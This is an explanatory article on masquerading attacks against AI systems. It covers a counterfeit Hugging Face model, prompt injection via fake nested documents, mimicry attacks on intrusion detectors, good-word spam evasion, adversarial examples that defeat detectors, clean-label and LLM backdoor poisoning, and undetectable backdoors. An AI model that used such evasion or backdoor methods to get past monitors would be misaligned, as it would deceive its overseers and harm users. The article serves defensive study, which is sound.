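# Masquerading attacks on AI systems: how malicious inputs and components pass as legitimate ones

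## What masquerading is and why trust checks can be fooled

In computer security, masquerading means making something malicious look legitimate so that a person or program lets it through. In May 2026, a page on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, offered what looked like OpenAI's newly released Privacy Filter and copied the real page's description almost word for word. The security company HiddenLayer found that the download included a script that fetched password-stealing malware onto Windows machines, and that the page reached first place on the site's trending list before Hugging Face removed it (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026).

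An AI system takes in many artifacts, meaning items its operator did not make, such as training data, model files, software packages, tools and written instructions. An artifact normally has to pass a trust check before the system uses it. A trust check is any test by which a person, program or model decides whether to accept an artifact, such as a malware scan or, quite often, an engineer's glance at the publisher's name.

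### The definition in MITRE ATLAS

The usual reference is ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, started in 2020. ATLAS lists masquerading as AML.T0074. Attackers "manipulate features of their artifacts to make them appear legitimate or benign" to users, security tools or both (MITRE ATLAS, 2026). These features include an artifact's name, location, metadata and apparent file type.

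MITRE added the ATLAS entry in April 2025, but took its wording from technique T1036, the masquerading entry in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers and networks. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1036 Masquerading* reproduces that older entry. ATLAS kept three of its sentences unchanged and dropped a fourth about renaming system utilities. ATT&CK's separate entry for mobile phones, which MITRE D3FEND's *Masquerading* reproduces, adds "appearance" to name and location. This addition suits AI artifacts well, because a copied model page deceives users as much by its appearance as by its address.

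Those sentences were not specific to AI, and they end the copy of the older entry on PromptRiskDB, a third-party database. In July 2026 MITRE extended the entry to cover reclaimed names on registries, which are public sites from which people and programs download models, packages, tools or other artifacts. An address on a registry has two parts. In openai/privacy-filter, "openai" is the namespace, which identifies the publisher, and "privacy-filter" is the name of the model. If a publisher deletes or renames its account, the old namespace can become free, and an attacker can register it. Software that still requests the old address then receives the attacker's file.

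The July release of ATLAS (2026.07) grades masquerading "Realized", the top of its maturity scale. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) explains that the scale reflects the level of evidence behind a technique's use; the bottom grade, "Feasible", means that a technique has worked in a research setting. The release also files masquerading under the tactic Defense Evasion, whose summary mentions only the evasion of AI-enabled security software. That summary is too narrow, because masquerading so often deceives people. ATLAS kept this heading even though ATT&CK had split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* notes that masquerading went to Stealth.

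### Impersonation, obfuscation and malware

In masquerading, an attacker falsifies a property of a thing to deceive the person or system that inspects it. Masquerading differs from related techniques in what the attacker falsifies and whom this deceives.

Impersonation (AML.T0073) falsifies an identity. The attacker poses as a colleague, an executive or a supplier and persuades a target to act on the attacker's behalf. A convincing email can be enough, without any disguised artifact. Impersonation and masquerading often occur together, because every file on a registry has a publisher, and a counterfeit file is more persuasive when the attacker also fakes the publisher's identity.

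Prompt obfuscation (AML.T0068) hides a prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that a model obeys as if it came from someone entitled to instruct it. The text might be in white letters on a white page or in an encoding that a filter does not decode. A human reader or a filter misses it, but the model still processes it. This differs from masquerading because the attacker makes no false claim about what the text is. ATLAS does not apply this distinction strictly. In one of its case studies, researchers emailed instructions to a user of Microsoft's Copilot assistant and phrased them as ordinary business prose. ATLAS classifies the phrasing as obfuscation, although it is arguably masquerading because it works by resemblance.

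Malware is defined by what code does when it runs, whereas masquerading is about how the code got accepted. Code can do damage without pretending to be anything. ATLAS similarly suggests that, for AI agent tools, "malicious package" may be a better description than "tool poisoning" when a package only carries conventional malware and doesn't change the tool's stated function.

### Where the checks sit

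Developers start building an AI product with a dataset, which they collect from the web or download from a published collection. The check at this stage is a filter for bad samples or wrong labels. ATLAS recommends that dataset repositories inspect submissions before listing them and quarantine any that are poisoned.

Training turns the data into a model, and the developer saves the model's learned numbers, called weights, in a file. Many of these files have used pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone loads the file. At this stage, a scanner can search the file for dangerous code, and a tester can run the model and examine its answers. The file then goes to a registry, which may scan it again. People who download it mostly judge it by its name, description and rank in a list.

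The model may later become part of an agent, which is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent, as able to make decisions and complete tasks "without continuous human oversight". Agents can find and call outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They can also load skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that give an agent a new ability. Skills have their own registries, such as ClawHub. In an agent, the model does much of the checking. It reads a tool's description, decides whether the tool fits the task, and interprets the result. A user may have to approve the action, but the approval screen may not show everything the model has read.

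### Five features that stand in for safety

None of these checks can directly test whether an artifact is harmful, because that depends on what it will do later, on another machine and with inputs that nobody has supplied yet. A check therefore has to rely on a feature that legitimate artifacts usually have and malicious ones usually lack.

A stand-in for legitimacy, such as a careful description, is informative only while legitimate models have it more often than malicious ones. Suppose that 95% of legitimate models come with a careful description, and 5% of malicious ones do. Seeing a careful description then multiplies the odds that a model is legitimate by 19. Once attackers copy descriptions and 95% of their models have one too, seeing one leaves the odds unchanged. The check is then worthless, even though neither the check nor the behavior of honest publishers has changed. How soon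 this happens depends largely on how hard the feature is to fake.

A stricter check also flags more benign items. Recall is the share of malicious items that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign items that it wrongly flags. Suppose a registry has 100,000 uploads, 100 of them malicious. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 90 malicious uploads and raises 999 false alarms, about eleven for each real find. Someone has to review these alarms, which makes it quite tempting to loosen the detector.

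A name is the easiest sign of trustworthiness to fake. Typosquatting, or registering a name that people easily mistake for a trusted one, takes little more than a new account. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (5stars217, 2024) reported that any Hugging Face user, with any email address, could create an organisation under any unused name. The user could then have the platform send official-looking invitations to a real company's staff. Some employees found the false organisation without an invitation and asked to join. The researcher let them in with permission to upload, and the organisation attracted genuine models as a result. Reclaiming a name that someone else has given up is about as easy, though the attacker has to wait until one becomes free. MITRE ATT&CK's *Masquerading* describes a precedent from ordinary intrusions, in which attackers delete an account and create another with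 the same name.

Content is what a scanner or reviewer finds on opening the artifact. Getting harmful code past an inspection takes more skill than copying a description, but the attacker can often test the code privately against the same scanner and reuse a disguise that works. In the counterfeit Privacy Filter, decoy code with a dummy model and fake training output came before the harmful part, so a reader who skimmed the opening lines would have seen a plausible model loader.

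A check can also run the artifact and watch its behaviour, which ought to be harder to defeat because the attacker has to supply something that works. But an artifact can be built to detect the test. ATLAS describes malware that hides its main functions if it finds signs of a virtual machine, the sealed environment in which analysts run suspicious programs. An attacker can also use a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. This doesn't always require training a model. In one ATLAS case study, the attacker changes only a genuine model's chat template, a small bundled program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. The weights are untouched, so the model behaves normally without the trigger.

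Attackers can gain popularity, in the form of downloads, likes, stars or a place in a ranking, in two ways. The easier way is to use false accounts. HiddenLayer examined the 667 accounts that had liked the counterfeit Privacy Filter and found that 657 had names in one of two machine-like patterns. The names alone do not prove fraud, but HiddenLayer's conclusion that someone had almost certainly inflated the figures is hard to dispute. The harder way, which ATLAS calls reputation inflation, takes time and honest work. The owner of a developer account builds a real history by publishing harmless software and waiting for real users. A reviewer who examines the account at this stage will find nothing false.

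For language models, the most important stand-in for trustworthiness is the channel through which a message arrives. Each passage a model receives has a role, a label that marks it as coming from the system's operator, the user, a tool or the model itself. The model should give an operator's instruction more weight than a sentence in a web page. But labels and contents reach the model as one sequence of text, so a passage with little authority can imitate one with more. The attacker may only need to send an email. ATLAS gives an example from assistants that retrieve documents from a database before they answer. An attacker writes a document that contains a second, false document with its own title, author and date, and the model mistakes the false document for a separate search result. Monitoring tools miss it, and nobody can delete it directly, because it has no entry of its own in the database.

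### The review gap

All five stand-ins share a weakness because a check examines an artifact at one time and the system uses it at another. The review gap is the difference between what was reviewed and what runs later. An attacker who can exploit this gap does not need to disguise anything during the review.

A trusted component can become malicious through an update. ATLAS uses the term "rug pull" for a publisher who releases a legitimate component, gains users and then pushes a malicious version. According to ATLAS, this works because organisations tend to look hardest at a component when they first consider adopting it. An attacker can also replace a trusted component by reclaiming its publisher's deleted name, without any update by the original publisher. The research team Unit 42 illustrates this with a dental-imaging model whose makers delete their organisation from Hugging Face. An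 attacker recreates the organisation and uploads a compromised model under the old name, which puts every program that refers to the model at risk. Developers might assume the model is still safe because its name still works, even though the attacker has restored that name.

An artifact can also fetch its harmful part from elsewhere when it runs. The script in the counterfeit Privacy Filter fetched its instructions from a public text-sharing page, so its operator could replace the malware without changing the files a scanner would examine. Even during review, the user interface may show a human reviewer a less complete description of an agent tool than the model receives.

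Pinning the version is a partial remedy. SC Media reported that a developer whose program loads a model from Hugging Face can specify an exact revision, and the program will then accept only that revision even if the namespace changes hands. Pinning does not help if the pinned file downloads something else, or if the tool runs on its publisher's server, where the user has no file to pin. It also delays fixes until someone updates the pin. Digital signatures can add verifiable evidence of who made an artifact and whether it has changed since (its provenance), but a signed file may still be harmful.

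When a registry removes a malicious tool after an attack is discovered, it removes only the listing. ATLAS warns that copies users have already installed may keep working as the attacker intended.

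## Detecting impostors and disguised spam, 1980–2012

The earliest research on masquerading dealt with people who used someone else's computer account. Researchers later applied detection methods that grew out of this work to programs and email. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consulting study of how a customer could improve security with its usage records, called such a person a masquerader. A masquerader could be an outsider who had got past the login or an employee who had obtained a colleague's password. The password check could not stop either, because anyone with the right password "is a legitimate user as far as the computer system is concerned".

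Anderson proposed looking at what happened after the login. A masquerader's activity is added to the account owner's, so it might appear in the records as use at odd hours, unusually frequent use, or an unusual choice of programs and files. This only works if the owner has regular habits, since no login time is suspicious for someone who logs in at all hours. Anderson still expected masqueraders to be easier to detect than employees who misused their own access, because those employees might not depart from their usual patterns.

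Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at SRI International, turned the idea of detecting impostors by their behavior into a general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her system keeps a statistical profile of each user and raises an alarm when new activity differs too much from it, for instance when a measurement is more than a set number of standard deviations from the user's average. The design assumes that an impostor behaves unlike the account's owner, for example by browsing through directories when the owner usually writes and compiles programs.

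### Testing the assumption with spliced commands

Researchers had trouble testing this assumption because few organisations would release records of real break-ins. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues created artificial ones for *Computer Intrusion* (2001). They recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 users of the Unix operating system, keeping only the command names for privacy. They then spliced commands from 20 of the users into the records of the other 50.

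Each target's first 5,000 commands served as a clean profile. The rest came in blocks of 100, each entirely from the owner or entirely from an impostor. An impostor had a 1% chance of appearing in each block and, once present, an 80% chance of staying for the next. This produced 40 intrusions, just under 5% of the test data. The investigators ran their methods without knowing where the intrusions were.

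| Method | What it measures | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes one-step Markov | Whether commands follow one another as they usually do for this user | 69.3% | 6.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Longer command patterns, or command frequencies when many commands are unfamiliar | 49.3% | 3.2% |
| IPAM | How often the next command is among the four most likely ones | 41.1% | 2.7% |
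| Uniqueness | Commands that are new for this user and rare among other users | 39.4% | 1.4% |
| Sequence-Match | Resemblance between the latest ten commands and the user's past sequences | 36.8% | 3.7% |
| Compression | How well the block compresses together with the user's past commands | 34.2% | 5.0% |

The researchers aimed for a false positive rate of 1% with four of the methods, but none of the four met that target. When they later adjusted the thresholds, the best methods missed about 70% of impostor blocks at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 30% at 5%.

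The methods also missed different intrusions. One impostor used three commands that the account's owner had often used, but never in that order. The methods that tracked the order of commands raised an alarm, while the scores based on rare commands and on compression fell, indicating especially normal activity.

Maxion and Townsend (2002), in *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*, got better results on the same data with a simpler method. Their naive Bayes classifier ignores the order of commands. It estimates how often the owner types each command and how often everyone else does, and multiplies these probabilities over a block of commands. If a command makes up 10% of the owner's typing and 2% of other people's, each use of it multiplies the odds in the owner's favour by five. The classifier, which also updated its profiles during use, had a recall of 61.5% at a false positive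 rate of 1.3%. Uniqueness, the earlier method with the closest false positive rate, had a recall of 39.4%. Maxion and Townsend still considered their classifier unfit for use, because it missed too many impostors and raised too many false alarms.

They then tested every user as an impostor against each of the other 49 to find out where the errors came from. Some users passed as others without trying. The most successful, User 38, did so in 67% of blocks. About 70% of this user's training data consisted of command sequences that at least ten users shared, perhaps because they came from scripts built into the computing environment. User 30, who used only five different commands, never passed as anyone. Users whose habits were close to the average were the easiest to impersonate.

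The impostors in these experiments were ordinary users doing their own work, unaware that their commands would be spliced into someone else's record. Schonlau and colleagues regarded this as a worst case for detection, since a real intruder would probably do something unusual and stand out more. That is reasonable for an intruder who makes no effort to blend in, but the splicing design could not show what would happen if an intruder studied the owner's habits and copied them. User 38 went undetected two-thirds of the time without trying, which suggests that deliberate imitation would often succeed.

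The block size may also have made the detectors look better than they were. Maxion and Townsend thought a sensible intruder would finish in far fewer than 100 commands. In a preliminary test with blocks of ten, their classifier's recall fell to 50.4% and its false positive rate rose to 2.1%.

### Attacks that imitate normal activity

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, instead assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works. They studied detectors that monitor programs rather than people. A running program constantly makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, send data and so on. The standard detector first records every sequence of six consecutive calls that a program makes in normal use, then treats any sequence not on this list as a sign of attack.

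A simplified version that checks runs of two calls shows the weakness. Suppose a mail program always repeats four calls in order: open, read, write, close. The detector's list then contains the pairs open–read, read–write, write–close and close–open. An attacker who controls the program wants to open a protected file and write to it, but the pair open–write is not on the list and would raise an alarm. The attacker therefore adds a read between the two calls and ignores the result. The new pairs, open–read and read–write, are both on the list. The detector misses the change to the protected file because it records only the names of the calls, not which file they affect.

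Wagner and Soto called this a mimicry attack. A longer run requires more padding, but they found that almost any system call could serve as padding, because detectors also ignored whether a call had succeeded. The attacker needs to know roughly what the list contains. It is fairly safe to assume the attacker does, since the same software on the same operating system tends to behave alike on different machines.

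They also showed that a mimicry attack is possible if and only if the detector accepts at least one call sequence that achieves the attacker's goal, including padded versions. For detectors of this type, a program can search for such a sequence automatically, and theirs took less than a second. A defender could run the same search before relying on a detector.

Wagner and Soto tried to get an existing attack on a file server past pH, a detector that flags unusual sequences of system calls and whose source code was public, by padding the attack with harmless calls. pH caught the original attack. Their first search for a padded version failed because three of the attack's calls never appeared in the server's normal activity. They then rewrote the attack to do similar damage without those calls, and found a version that would raise no alarm. It contained eight calls needed for the attack and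 more than a hundred calls of padding.

Wagner and Soto tested their argument on only one server program on one system. They checked the padded sequence against the list of normal runs but never carried out the attack on a protected machine. Their experiment still shows that a detector can catch an attack in its usual form and miss a disguised version that does similar harm. They advised designers to monitor the details of each call and whether it failed, and to keep the list of normal behaviour as small as possible. A shorter list gives the attacker less to imitate but usually causes more false alarms.

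### Spam and the innocent word

Spammers were already adapting to detectors in this way, adding harmless words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. When filters caught up, they changed their tricks. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described this in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier loses a little when it lets spam through and much more when it blocks a legitimate message. The adversary gains when spam gets through, but every change reduces that gain because a heavily altered message may no longer sell anything.

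The game begins with an ordinary naive Bayes filter, trained on unaltered mail. For each blocked message, the adversary finds the cheapest set of changes that would get it through, and makes them if they cost less than the gain. The classifier's side then builds a new filter that anticipates this move. Given a message x′, the new filter works out which spam messages the adversary would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

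P(x′ seen | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every original message x that the adversary would send as x′.

A message can therefore look innocent and still count as probable spam, if it is just what a disguised advertisement would look like.

Dalvi and colleagues tested an ordinary spam filter and their new one on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When the adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the new filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the adversary instead replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

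These figures rest on the generous assumption that each side knows the other's costs and methods, and that the adversary makes exactly the move the new filter is designed to counter. When the researchers let the game continue for more rounds, the filter's performance swung between two levels. Words the adversary had used heavily came to look suspicious, so the adversary dropped them, then used them again once they looked innocent.

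In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that attackers have perfect knowledge of a filter, and studied attackers who learn about it by sending test messages. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, published the same year, they measured how much an attacker needs to know. A good word attack adds words typical of legitimate email without changing the rest of the message.

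The attack works because many filters use a linear score. Each word has a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. If the threshold is 2.0 and a message contains "free" (+1.2), "prize" (+1.0) and "click" (+0.8), the total is 3.0 and the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "seminar" (−0.4), "minutes" (−0.4) and "Thursday" (−0.3), the total falls to 1.9 and the message gets through with the advertisement intact. Adversarial examples, the altered inputs that fool neural networks, can exploit a similar accumulation of small effects.

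The weights in real filters are smaller than these. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and scaled the weights so that a typical blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. In the naive Bayes filter, the average negative weight was about −0.024, so a spammer would need about 41 average good words to get that message through. Eight words would be enough if they had the strongest negative weights, around −0.13.

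The spammer has to find the good words. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. Common English words worked, but it took roughly 850 or more. Words much more frequent in ordinary text than in spam did far better. With the best source text for each filter, fewer than 150 such words got half of the blocked spam through. A spammer without feedback might choose the wrong source, however. News articles were the best source against the naive Bayes filter, with 112 words needed, and the worst against the other filter, with 735.

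An attacker who could send test messages and learn which ones the filter blocked could avoid most of this guesswork, and needed only 30 words to get half of the blocked spam past either filter. The attacker could identify words with negative weights without seeing the weights, by adding each word to a message just above the spam threshold and checking whether the message then got through.

The second filter, a maximum entropy model, missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on unaltered mail. But some of its negative weights were much larger, so a spammer who found the right words could disguise a message with fewer of them. A test on ordinary mail would not have shown this weakness.

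In preliminary tests, Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining reduced the effect of good words, especially when the most recent messages counted for more. But a filter that learns from users' labels can adapt only after people have received and labelled some disguised messages.

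## Disguised inputs, training data and networks, 2013–2026

The image classifiers of the 2010s could be fooled by disguises that people cannot see, unlike the words spammers had used to disguise their messages. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) changed photographs so slightly that they looked the same, but AlexNet, a leading neural network of the time, labelled several of them as ostriches. The researchers called such images adversarial examples. Later work showed that an attacker can also hide an attack in the data that trains a network or in the network itself.

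### Adversarial examples

To a network, an image is a long list of numbers x, which give the brightness and colour of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Let f(x) be the label that the network assigns. An attacker who wants the label t looks for the smallest change r that produces it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = t, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Researchers often set a limit instead, and count an altered image x′ as an adversarial example only if ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε for some small ε. With p = 0 the norm counts the altered pixels, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single value. All of these measures only roughly indicate whether a person would notice the change.

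Szegedy's group found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. This was surprising because researchers had generally assumed that a network would give the same label to all images very close to one it classified correctly. Random noise seems to confirm that assumption, since a network still got 51% of handwritten digits right after the group added so much noise that people could hardly read them. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy to zero.

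Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples mainly because they behave in a largely linear way, so small effects add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that a network's score for "ostrich" is a weighted sum of these values, and that each weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. An attacker raises every value with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers the others by 0.01. Each change adds only 0.00001 to the score, but together they add 1.5, which could easily be enough to change the label. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.004. A person sees no difference in the image because each value moves by only 1% of its range.

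An attacker doesn't always need access to the target network and can instead practise on a private substitute. Szegedy and colleagues took adversarial images of digits made for one network and tested them on others, which misclassified between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair of networks. Some also fooled networks trained on entirely different images.

### Ten detectors and an attacker who knew about them

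By 2017 no defence reliably made networks label adversarial examples correctly, so several research groups tried to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Their attack searches for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′).

The first part keeps the image close to the original. The second part, ℓ, shrinks as the score of the attacker's chosen label overtakes the highest score among the other labels. The constant c sets the balance between the two parts. When Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector they knew about, they changed the objective to also penalise any image the detector would flag.

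The table gives their results for five of the detectors. Their tests used two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of colour photographs.

| What the detector relies on | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who knows the detector |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" label, learned from examples | Flags 98.5% on digits | Attack always succeeds, with changes 10% larger |
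| A second network that reads the first one's inner layers | Recall of 81% at a false positive rate of 28% on photographs | Attack succeeds with changes 34% larger, still invisible |
| Similarity to the internal features of training images | Works on digits, fails on photographs | Attack succeeds on digits with changes 86% larger, which people begin to notice |
| Whether the label stays the same when parts of the network switch off at random | Flags 75% on digits and 95% on photographs | Attack succeeds 98% of the time, with changes five times larger on photographs but still invisible |
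| Whether a slight blur restores the right label | Corrects 80% on digits | Attack succeeds with no larger changes |

The random switching, known as dropout, resisted the attacks best, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten they had not completely broken. Detectors that used another neural network did worst, presumably because the same kind of attack works on both networks.

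Another of the ten detectors relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial digits that was an artifact of the dataset. The edge pixels of the natural digits are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks had left faint values there. An attacker could probably have avoided detection by leaving the edges unchanged. The difference disappeared in the photographs, which have no blank border.

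The original tests had often been too easy. For example, the detector that used a network's inner layers caught 99% of images from two older and weaker attacks. Carlini and Wagner recommended that designers try to defeat their own detectors with full knowledge of how those detectors work, and report recall at a false positive rate of 1%. Wagner had made a similar argument in 2002 about intrusion detectors.

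These experiments used images at most 32 pixels wide, but the two researchers cited earlier evidence that larger images are even easier to attack. Later networks have the same weakness. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) analyzes mathematically why it is so common in convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier.

### The Cylance bypass

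An attacker can alter a malicious program more freely than a photograph, because the program has to keep working but doesn't have to look unchanged. In July 2019 the Australian company Skylight Cyber used this to get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that judged files with machine learning. According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution*, Skylight added text from a harmless video game file to 384 malicious programs, and the product missed almost 90% of them. It also missed all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019.

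TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports Skylight's explanation that the model relied heavily on strings, the readable text inside a file, and was strongly biased towards the game. The added text did nothing when the program ran, but the model treated it as evidence that the file was harmless, just as spam filters had done with good words. Skylight called the method a universal bypass because an attacker could reuse the same text instead of working out a new disguise for each program.

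TechTarget noted that it was unclear how well the method would work against other products. In *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Loeb (2019) accepted that Skylight had found something but criticised it for publishing before telling Cylance.

### Poisoned data with correct labels

Sometimes an attacker cannot alter a classifier's input but can reach its training data. The attacker could add examples with wrong labels, but a person checking the dataset might notice them. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that the attack can work even when all the labels are correct.

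Their method, feature collision, exploits the way a network simplifies an image. The network's layers reduce the pixels to a shorter list of numbers, called features, and the last layer draws a boundary between the classes. Two images that look nothing alike can have nearly the same features. Suppose an attacker wants a network to mistake a particular photograph of a fish for a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog and alters it imperceptibly until its features nearly match those of the fish. A person who checks the altered photograph correctly labels it "dog". During training, the boundary shifts to put this photograph on the dog side, and the fish ends up there too because its features are nearly the same. The attacker never alters the photograph of the fish, so a detector for adversarial examples has no alteration to find when the network later receives it.

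Shafahi and colleagues took an existing network and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. They repeated this for 1,099 different target images, adding one poisoned image to the training set each time, and the attack always worked. The network's accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have raised suspicion.

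The set-up partly explains the perfect score. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights but was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poisoned one. The attacker also knew the network's weights, though not the rest of the training data. When the researchers retrained all the layers of another network, its early layers learned to process a single poisoned image like any other member of its class, which made the attack much harder. With about 50 poisoned images and a faint overlay of the target on each, the attack succeeded up to 60% of the time. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful attacks of this type on deep networks trained from scratch.

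### How much poison a language model needs

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the public web. Until recently, researchers expressed the amount of poisoned text an attacker would need as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters, the largest on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor the largest model, whereas an earlier benchmark of 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

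The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, varying the model's size, the amount of clean text and the number of poisoned documents. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. This backdoor worked with 250 documents at every size from 600 million parameters up, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text; 100 documents were not enough. The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. In those tests the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

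The poisoned documents in the main experiment were hardly disguised. Each one ended in a long run of random text that any reader would have noticed, but 260 billion tokens of training data are too many for people to read. The researchers did not test whether an automatic filter would have caught the documents, or whether such a backdoor would survive realistic safety training afterwards. Further training on clean text did slowly weaken one of their backdoors. Training a model to do something more complicated than produce gibberish might also take more poisoned documents.

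Clean data made little difference in those experiments, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding it makes the poison work. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model's output can carry statistical traces that another copy of the same model picks up in training. A copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers trained a new copy on the same 5,000 lists and 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

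The effect does not depend on hidden traces. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7". On digits the attacker had never poisoned, the patch made the classifier answer "7" 9.8% of the time. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

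Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. Michael's name and the number task always occur together, so the training data cannot show which of them goes with German. Training tends to attribute the German to the task, because the task is a much larger part of each example than the name, and the German then fails to appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the likelier cue. Clarke and colleagues summarise this in a simple statistical model:

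L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)).

L is the strength of the hidden behaviour when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated, q is zero and L stays at about 0.03.

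The formula reproduces the overall pattern but cannot explain why one of the two language models learned German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. The findings are probably compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, whose models always had plenty of clean text to provide the contrast.

A reviewer could train a test model on a submitted dataset, find no bad behaviour and approve it, but a developer who then mixed it with similar clean data could end up with a backdoored model. Inspecting the dataset more carefully would not prevent this. So far the evidence comes from small models and from poison that the researchers made themselves. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, that training data can pass a safety monitor and still make a model misaligned.

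### Backdoored networks and the undetectability theorem

A company that trains a model for someone else controls the whole process, not just some of the data. The best-known early demonstration of a backdoor is BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017. They trained a network on mislabelled images that carried a special pattern, and the network learned to connect the pattern with the wrong label. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces the work that followed. Researchers changed the triggers from image patterns to particular words, and then to less conspicuous features such as writing style or sentence structure. With language models, the hidden behaviour expanded from wrong labels to harmful answers and exploitable code.

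Each new detector prompted better-hidden backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings defenders cannot detect a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

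The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the firm's classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The weaker version of the definition covers black-box tests, which can only submit inputs and observe the answers, and the stronger version covers white-box tests, which can also examine all the weights.

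The black-box proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The firm builds a signature checker into the classifier, and the checker controls the output whenever part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Without the key, it is practically impossible to find even one input for which the altered classifier and the original give different outputs. This works for any classifier if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, as most cryptographers believe. But the construction is not designed to hide the checker from someone who reads the weights.

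In the white-box version, the firm follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. The bank could inspect the data, the weights and those numbers without finding anything. For one type of network, detecting the backdoor would mean solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that also underlie modern encryption. For another type, the proof assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data.

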